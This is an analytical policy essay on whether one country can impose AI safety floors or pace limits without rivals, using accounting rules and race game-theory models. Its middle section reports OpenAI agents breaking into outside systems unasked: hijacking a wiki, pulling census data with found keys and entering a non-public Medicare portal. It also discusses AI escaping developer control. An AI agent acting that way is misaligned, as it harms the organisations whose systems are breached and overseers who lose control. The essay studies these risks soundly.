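# Acting Alone on AI: Safety Floors, Pace Limits and the Need for Reciprocity

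## Safety floors, pace limits and the claim that only one needs partners

Many of the dangers that AI laws address cross national borders, beyond the reach of any one country's laws. A government that wants to regulate the most capable AI systems therefore has to decide whether to bind its own companies now or wait until rival countries bind theirs. Many supporters of binding law think one country can impose minimum safety requirements on its own developers with little loss of competitiveness, but that limits on how fast AI advances would give rivals an advantage unless they accepted the limits too.

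The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI systems had begun to take over building their more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed the call. Within days Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) noted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

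### Two kinds of rule

A safety floor is a minimum safety requirement that every covered developer must meet. Mandatory testing is a plain example. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that US law should make developers test advanced models for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Incident reporting is another. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander goes through the two best-known American state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and finds much the same short list in both: the biggest companies must publish a safety policy, leave whistleblowers alone, check whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer is yes or if something goes badly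 wrong in testing. (American politicians also use "floor" for a federal minimum that individual states may exceed. Amodei uses the word that way in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It is a different idea.)

A pace limit is a rule that restricts how fast AI capabilities may grow. One example is a compulsory wait. In November 2026 Amodei suggested requiring a developer with a significantly stronger new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Another example is a cap on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. A government could restrict how much compute developers put into research without limiting how much AI they sell. A full pause is the extreme case. Some rules, such as a test that a model must pass before training may continue, are hard to classify as either a safety floor or a pace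 limit.

Both kinds of rule mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* observes that companies from these two countries are far ahead of everyone else. An argument about "rivals" is therefore, in practice, about the United States and China. Slowing companies in a country such as Brazil would have little effect on the competition, but if Washington slows its companies, only China is in a position to overtake them soon.

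A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. The think tank Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. This lead is different from the American advantage in compute, though commentators often slide from the first to the second, which is more reassuring. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the compute advantage at about nine to one. Using 2025 figures, Alexander estimated that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, much longer than "several months". Part of the explanation must be that a follower can read published methods, steal unpublished ones, or practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability.

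### The argument, premise by premise

People rarely set the argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. A safety floor costs little compared with the lead.
2. A safety floor protects the country that adopts it even if no other country copies it.
3. A pace limit spends the lead directly.
4. A rival will not slow down just because the leader has.
5. Losing the lead is very costly.

If all five hold, a country can impose safety floors on its own developers without waiting for other countries. For pace limits, it should wait for reciprocity, meaning that rivals accept a comparable restriction by treaty, by parallel law or in practice.

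The argument depends largely on a safety floor setting a country back far less than a pace limit would. Alexander asked people who work at AI companies what the usual safety bills would cost them, and they suggested about 1% of the cost of training a model, mostly in complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands. A country that could have trained a model ten times bigger than its rival's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger. By his estimate, a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If time tracks the logarithm of compute, the 2% loss is worth about three to six days.

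A serious pace limit causes a longer delay than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project ran Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days through a model of AI progress, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland attaches high uncertainty to both figures. Still, the difference between a delay of days and one of months is large, and it matters a lot when the lead is several months.

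"Directly" needs qualifying, though. Lifland also looked at a six-week delay to a single large training run, with research continuing in the meantime, and found that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The length of a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how much lead it uses up; what matters is whether it holds back research. The argument also assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. *America First*, a Substack essay, questions this assumption. If Chinese developers advance largely by distilling American models, then slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, and the lead would survive. The essay calls this speculation and offers "a few interesting tweets" as evidence, which is not much to base a policy on. But it is possible, and if it turned out to be true, the argument's third premise would fail.

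Events in the summer of 2026 support the claim that a safety floor protects the country that adopts it. Parrack lists several incidents involving OpenAI's agents besides the one at Hugging Face: they took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, pulled US census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. None of this activity came from China, so an American rule that kept American agents inside their test environments would have protected those organisations whatever Beijing did. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) relies on a similar distinction between making AI safer and slowing it down, since the United States can have a security interest in safer AI without slowing its development.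 Some floors also help protect the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models, and the same protections make those models harder for Chinese spies to steal.

The claim that a rival will not slow down voluntarily usually rests on game theory. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, as Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why slowing down alone does not work. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be completely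 rational for both to keep pushing. A pause by the leader might even encourage the follower to push harder. A reply to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points to the Chinese Communist Party's record of investing heavily in whatever it comes to see as a strategic opportunity.

The early evidence fits this premise, as Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Scott Singer doubts that this stance is permanent. His exchange with his Carnegie Endowment colleague Anton Leicht, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), suggests that it may well change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The premise denies only that a rival will slow down *just because* the leader has, so it leaves room for a leader who slows down and then bargains or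 threatens. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will never sign a deal that fixes it in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling China to bargain for a mutual deal.

### Which of this is fact and which is value

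Measurement or experience could in principle settle the premises about how burdensome a safety floor is, whom it protects, how much of a lead a pace limit uses up and how a rival responds, but nobody has measured these things well.

The claim that losing the lead would do great harm is of a different sort. It is partly a forecast of what the Chinese government would do with the stronger systems and whether the United States could recover, and partly a value judgement about how bad such a world would be and how much risk is worth running to avoid it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic likewise holds in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, where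 he named Chinese dominance as the single greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Others find these arguments poorly supported. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but his descendants do not rule the world. If AI is a technology like electricity or the car, then coming second is survivable and the case for waiting weakens. If AI is far more powerful than that, coming second matters more, but building it in a hurry is also more dangerous. Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes strong enough to override every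 other source of national power, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

The conclusion depends on an assumption missing from the five premises, that "very costly" means worse than the danger that slowing down alone would avert. Two people can agree on every number above and still disagree about this assumption, because one fears a Chinese lead more and the other fears losing control of AI more.

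### Too costly, or no use

A country may want its rivals to adopt the same rule for two different reasons, which people often confuse. One is that a country that obeys the rule alone may fall too far behind. The other is that the rule may not work without reciprocity, because the danger from the rival's systems remains.

Suppose American companies had so much more compute that they could halve their research speed and stay ahead. Slowing down alone would no longer threaten their lead, but it might still do too little to reduce the risk. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or escape its developer's control, depends on its capabilities rather than on how it compares with other models. A Chinese model that gained these capabilities a year after an American one would still be dangerous. Leicht makes this point about companies within the United States, where he thinks a single major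 developer's refusal to join would leave almost as much risk as before, but his reasoning also applies across borders.

The remedies also differ. If the problem is that restraint could make the leader fall behind, the leader doesn't need the rival's consent, provided it can stay ahead in some other way, such as through export controls on chips or better security against theft. Amodei answers the objection about China roughly this way. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he holds that the United States has other means of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a fair reply to the worry about falling behind. It is a weaker reply to the worry that one side's precautions won't be effective alone, since export controls may delay a Chinese developer but do not make it test anything. The rival would have to restrain itself in a way that outsiders can check,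 and Singer describes the science of such checking as nascent.

Lifland's objection to Amodei combines the two reasons. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead lasts. On his view, if the United States slowed down alone, it would lose its lead before the risk was very small.

Floors also have limited effect when one country acts alone, which the usual statement of the argument overlooks. An American testing law binds OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot, which has released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Because the model's trained parameters are public, anyone can run and alter it, including people in the United States. The second premise is therefore only partly true, since a floor protects a country from its own developers but not from foreign ones. The contrast between floors and limits still holds because they differ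 in how much lead a country gives up. Partial protection is worth losing the few days of lead that a floor requires, but it may not be worth losing the several months that a pace limit requires.

### Who holds what

Alexander accepts nearly all of the argument. He thinks floors are too light a burden to affect the race, and notes that most people who want a pause, including the campaign group Pause AI, want a mutual one. Others, such as Senator Ted Cruz, think even floors are too heavy a burden. The law and security site Lawfare quotes him urging America to out-innovate China instead of saddling its developers with "European style regulations". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) examines the reasoning behind that view, which is that compliance costs stifle innovation, and that innovation drives economic growth and military advantage. Parrack thinks the leader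 could slow down alone, because America's real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not a lead of a few months in research.

Amodei's remarks about authoritarian states make his position look clearer than it is. His September plan seems to fit the standard view only in part. It begins with a step that Anthropic takes by itself and ends with global coordination, but the wait of 60 to 90 days is a pace limit, and he wants it in American law without requiring a promise from China. Lifland noticed that the November essay hardly mentions international coordination, and took Amodei to believe that a domestic slowdown could probably be enough.

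## What a country gains and loses by acting alone

Whether Amodei or Lifland is right about a purely American slowdown depends on how much safety a country gains from its own restraint, how much more it gains if rivals copy it, and what it gives up in the meantime.

### An accounting rule

Suppose a country is considering a restriction on its own developers. Acting alone pays when

B + rS > C + v(1 − r)D

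B is the safety the country gains at home whatever others do. S is the further safety it would gain if rivals followed fully, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which they follow. Among the losses, C is the cost of compliance, D is the number of months of lead the country would lose if nobody followed, and v is the value of one month of lead. Safety, compliance and lead are all measured in "points" so that they can be compared. The rule is only an aid to thinking, and the numbers below are hypothetical.

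A hypothetical testing law adds 4 points of safety at home, and 2 more if China copies it. Compliance subtracts 1 point, and the law shortens the country's lead by 0.2 months, or about six days. Each month of lead is worth 2 points. If China ignores the law completely (r = 0), the country gains 4 points and loses 1.4. The law would do more harm than good only if a month of lead were worth more than 15 points.

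The result is different for a six-month pause. Suppose the pause adds 5 points of safety at home and 10 more if China pauses too, while compliance takes away 2 points and losing six months of lead takes away 12 if China carries on. If China doesn't pause at all (r = 0), the country gains 5 points and loses 14. If China pauses fully (r = 1), the country gains 15 and loses 2. Gains equal losses when 5 + 10r = 2 + 12(1 − r), which gives r = 9/22, or about 0.41. The pause becomes worthwhile once China goes about 41% of the way, for instance by stopping for two and a half months of the six.

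The break-even point depends heavily on v:

| Value of a month of lead (v) | r above which the six-month pause pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

Someone who values a month of lead at half a point would favor a pause if China did almost anything in return, but at 10 points they would want China to do nearly all of what the United States does.

The rule is too simple in at least two places. It values every month of lead equally, but if the lead is only several months, a six-month pause may move the country from slightly ahead to slightly behind, and the month in which it falls behind could matter more than all the others. The rule also assumes that if China follows halfway, it delivers half the safety benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious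 developer determines the outcome for everyone. If so, partial following is worth less than the rule implies. For example, if China went halfway and delivered only a quarter of S (r² in place of r), the break-even point for the pause would rise from 41% to 52%.

### How beliefs change the game

China chooses r based partly on what it expects the United States to do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple model of this kind of choice. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses. If the builder loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of building it first, and only the first system affects the outcome.

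Let winning be worth 10 points and catastrophe −90, a ratio of nine to one that the essay also uses. In the tables, "slows" means not building. Each cell gives the American payoff, then the Chinese one. With a 5% chance that a builder loses control, the payoffs are:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 5 rather than 0 if China slows and −4.5 rather than −14 if China races. The same is true of China, so both race and get −4.5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get by both slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow does little by itself because each side would gain by breaking it.

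Now raise the chance of losing control to 20%:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. But if China slows, the United States now wants to slow as well, because 0 is better than −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It is stable for both countries to slow or for both to race, and which happens depends on how much each side trusts the other.

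The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control reaches W/(W + K), where W is the value of winning and K is the size of the catastrophe. Here that threshold is 10/100, or 10%. It rises with the value of winning. If winning is worth 40 points, the threshold is 31%, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again at a 20% risk.

The threshold therefore depends mostly on how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be, and people disagree about that ratio. The essay calls nine to one conservative and 99 to one plausible. A ratio of 99 to one would put the threshold at 1%. A commenter replied that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, and that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A ratio of one to one would put the threshold at 50%.

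How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, so the author correctly concludes that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does affect how sure each side must be that the other will slow before it slows too. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should slow if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be at least 67% sure.

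In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that checks on compliance could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their illustrative payoffs (read in the order their definition requires), mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and slowing alone 0. With those payoffs, a country does better to slow down if it is more than 11% sure its rival will too. But they pass too quickly over the danger of slowing alone, which should be much worse than 0 if, as they assume, the winner gets a decisive military advantage. If it were −50, the country would need to be about 86% sure.

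So far, slowing has never been the best reply to a rival that races, because a second racer adds no danger when only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) makes a similar assumption. In its one-shot model, both countries bear the full shared harm as soon as either accelerates. They face a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate, if that harm is smaller than the first mover's advantage times the extra chance of arriving first that a country gets by accelerating alone. Otherwise they face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is also stable.

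Suppose instead that each racer brings its own separate 20% chance of catastrophe, so that two racers together make it 36% likely:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −32.4, −32.4 |

Slowing is now the best choice for the United States whatever China does. If it slows alone, it still loses the race, but it prefers that to adding its own danger to China's. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author accepts that this can happen once a loser's system can also cause the catastrophe, and calls it a harmony game. With these payoffs, the harmony game begins at a risk of about 11%, just above the 10% at which the prisoner's dilemma ends. If the second racer adds only half as much extra risk, it begins at about 22%.

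How much a country gains by acting alone therefore depends a good deal on whether two racing countries are more dangerous than one, which is more a question about AI than about China. If the first superintelligence can suppress every later one, as the essay assumes, the second racer adds little danger. But each careless developer adds to the risk of lesser disasters, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

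*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds conditions under which a country should pause whatever its rival does. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a racer is more likely to win. If the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels plotted in the paper, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, each country should pause even if the other races.

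They also describe a case, which they call Subversion, that should worry a leader. In this case, the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a win is good. The frontrunner pauses because its lead lets it, while the laggard, facing the same danger, races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model understates what a country gives up through restraint, though, because a country that "pauses" can still win. Pausing here is closer to developing with great care than to stopping.

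### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Later writers on AI races keep returning to this model. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

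A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Another parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters in the race. Skill mostly decides the winner when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

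Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the teams settle there. If that exceeds 1, they take full precautions.

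If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead. Call the capability gap between the top two teams Δ and the hostility between teams e. To overtake, the second team must drop its safety below the leader's by at least Δ, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions in proportion to its lead, and more of them if the teams are less hostile. People on both sides of the argument about acting alone can use this result. One side can argue for protecting a lead, because the leader takes no precautions when its lead is zero, and the other can argue for giving some of it up, because a lead reduces danger only if the leader uses it to take precautions.

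With μ set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, since teams take the fewest risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. In the bottom row, though, the race is safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

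Extra teams also do not always raise the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The information result is not a good reason to keep the United States and China ignorant of each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studied the same question for states. When states learn about each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except when a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. That exception may well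 apply here, since people who favour racing generally believe that a small lead would be decisive.

In the original model, the teams also choose only once. They cannot respond to each other's choices or agree to slow down together, so the model is of little use for judging whether restraint by one side would bring restraint by the other.

### When the follower cuts corners, and when it stops

A pause changes the gap between leader and follower, and the follower's behaviour may depend on that gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is close behind, it takes the risk of deploying early in the hope of getting ahead,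 and the shared risk falls if it draws level.

The same pause could therefore have opposite effects, depending on how far behind the follower is. It might tempt a distant follower to gamble by letting it come close, but make a close and desperate one less likely to gamble by letting it draw level. The United States and China look more like the second case, since the best Chinese models are only several months behind, although few Americans would welcome a tie for the sake of safety.

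Stafford and his co-authors also warn supporters of safety floors that if competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to deploy more. The extra deployment cancels some of the benefit or even reverses it. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster for the same reason. A government that counts only the direct effect of a testing rule will overestimate B.

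Evidence about how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a two-person race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own chance of a setback at the end. The experimenters set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%.

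They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. The opponent mattered more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

The last two findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat the risk of a shared catastrophe. Still, it gives some support to the hope that one country's restraint will encourage others to show restraint, and to the fear that a country that falls behind will become reckless.

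*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies pushing a technology forward, and notes that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. The further the leader goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that wipes out both. A company that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. While the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each company keeps going regardless of what its rival does. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

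If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too, so stopping first is rational even without a treaty. In the accounting rule, r is close to 1 because one company's stopping leads its rival to stop.

Whether rivals stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped and how much each trusts the other to do so. If news of a stop travels slowly, each side would rather stop second, and if it travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither side ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens, even with faster news, when each side thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make it more attractive to wait for the other side to stop first, which eliminates an equilibrium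 in which both would have stopped at once.

A company in this model can never restart after stopping, whereas a government can end a pause whenever it likes. This makes a pause less risky to try, but also a weaker signal to a rival.

### What a lead is worth

In all these models the modeller sets the size of the prize, but real governments have to estimate it. Their estimates vary enormously because they disagree about what happens to the country that wins the race.

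Some people think a lead in AI at the right moment is worth almost everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He expected the first country to have an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, to gain a decisive advantage. He thought an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it.

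Katzke and Futerman spell out what this view requires. The jump in military power must be very sudden, because otherwise rivals could keep up with their own projects. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is not at that rival's mercy. If these demanding conditions fail, a lead may still be worth a lot, but v no longer outweighs every other term in the accounting rule.

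The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is nothing to win in that sense. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but AI has no equivalent end point, and no country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one unless it conquers or permanently subdues a rival. They also think that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

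Other writers also see AI competition as a long contest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as part of competing well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, and propose neither winning the race nor limiting its pace. On the long-contest view, a month's lead matters about as much as it would in any other important industry, so a country can give up some of its lead without serious harm.

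One good reply is that some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They answer that those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that is hard to copy, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

The other reply concerns recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect its returns to diminish, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks, and they expect rivals to catch up once their own systems enter the same cycle. They wrote this in May 2026, four months before Amodei said that the process had begun. Even if they are right about the long run, the months before then could be dangerous. Because progress would be faster during an intelligence explosion, a month's lead would mean a larger gap in capability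 than it did in 2024, so v may rise for a while even if it falls later.

Another objection is that winning the race may also harm the winner. Arbel and Tokson describe racing to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe as "a race toward a brick wall". Katzke and Futerman argue against people like Aschenbrenner using their own assumptions. If superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a great power, then a superintelligence outside human control could overpower the country that built it. Control is also hardest during the sudden jump in ability that would make the lead decisive. Even if the builders did keep control, a handful of people would hold power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, and democratic checks might not survive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative catastrophic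 risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The risk of losing control of a superintelligence is not enough by itself to stop a state from building one, as Katzke and Futerman's own example shows. Suppose Washington puts that risk at 10%. Suppose it also sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if the US doesn't, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

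However, the example treats the 20% as fixed. If American restraint, or a deal it made possible, brought the Chinese figure below 10%, the same government would do better to hold back. The example also assumes that Chinese dominance would be as bad as the end of humanity. Most people would presumably prefer Chinese dominance, and giving that preference any weight makes racing less attractive.

If an uncontrolled AI system would defeat its builder, the value of a lead depends on how the leading country uses it. A country with a three-month lead benefits if it spends that time testing and securing its systems, but gains nothing if it just reaches the dangerous point three months earlier, and may then be worse off than if it had come second.

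### How precautions look from the other side

Racing can also make a rival more dangerous. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, other states see those steps as a threat and respond, and everyone ends up less secure. Abraham and colleagues note that this is especially likely when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. They are hard to tell apart in AI, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them or to exploit them.

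Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race helps to create one. Each country's investment looks to the other like proof of hostile intent, which justifies more investment. Katzke and Futerman worry that if China believed an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. They think a country can race without that risk only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, the whole project stays secret, or its rivals believe they can still win. Enormous data centres make secrecy hard, and rivals believe they can win only when the race is close, so the comfortable lead that advocates of racing want would also alarm the other side most.

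Because of the security dilemma, a country that slows down alone may also make its rival less afraid, and so less inclined to hurry or to strike. But the rival has to see the restraint and believe in it, and an already suspicious government in Beijing may conclude that American companies have merely moved their best work out of sight. Safety floors depend less on the rival's trust. A rule that makes American developers test their models and report accidents does not threaten China, so it can deliver most of its benefits at home even if Beijing doubts the motive.

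## What safety floors cost the country that adopts them

Even when a safety floor works without Beijing's trust, the country that adopts it still has to pay. The belief that the cost is low comes in large part from Scott Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2% of the cost of training a model, or a few days of lead. He based it on a little arithmetic and some conversations about a year ago, and the companies' costs have changed since.

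### Where the 2% comes from

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay better than nonprofits, so he supposes that OpenAI would need $25 million to do similar work itself. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would add 0.1% to the cost at the low end of that range and 0.03% at the high end.

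The people he asked at AI companies put the cost ten times higher after allowing for complexity, staff and delay, and the first 1% comes from their estimate. The second 1% covers outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He had heard that campaigners would ask for these next, though he says he doesn't know the details.

Only a twentieth of the 2% comes from anything like a budget. The rest comes from the opinions of unnamed employees and a guess. The employees work for the companies that the laws would bind, so if they are biased, they probably overstate the burden. Even so, this is weak evidence for a number that so much of the argument depends on.

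The conversion to time assumes that every dollar spent on safety is a dollar less spent on compute. If tenfold compute is worth T days of lead, and a floor raises the cost of training by a fraction c, the country loses T × log₁₀(1 + c) days. Alexander's one to two years for T gives these results:

| Rise in the cost of training | Lead lost if tenfold compute is worth one year | Lead lost if it is worth two years |
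|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 3.1 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 64 days | 129 days |
| 100% | 110 days | 220 days |

A floor would have to raise training costs by 10% to 21% to use up a month of lead. Alexander's conclusion would hold even if he were wrong by a factor of five. The harder problem is deciding what base to use for the percentage.

### A much smaller training run

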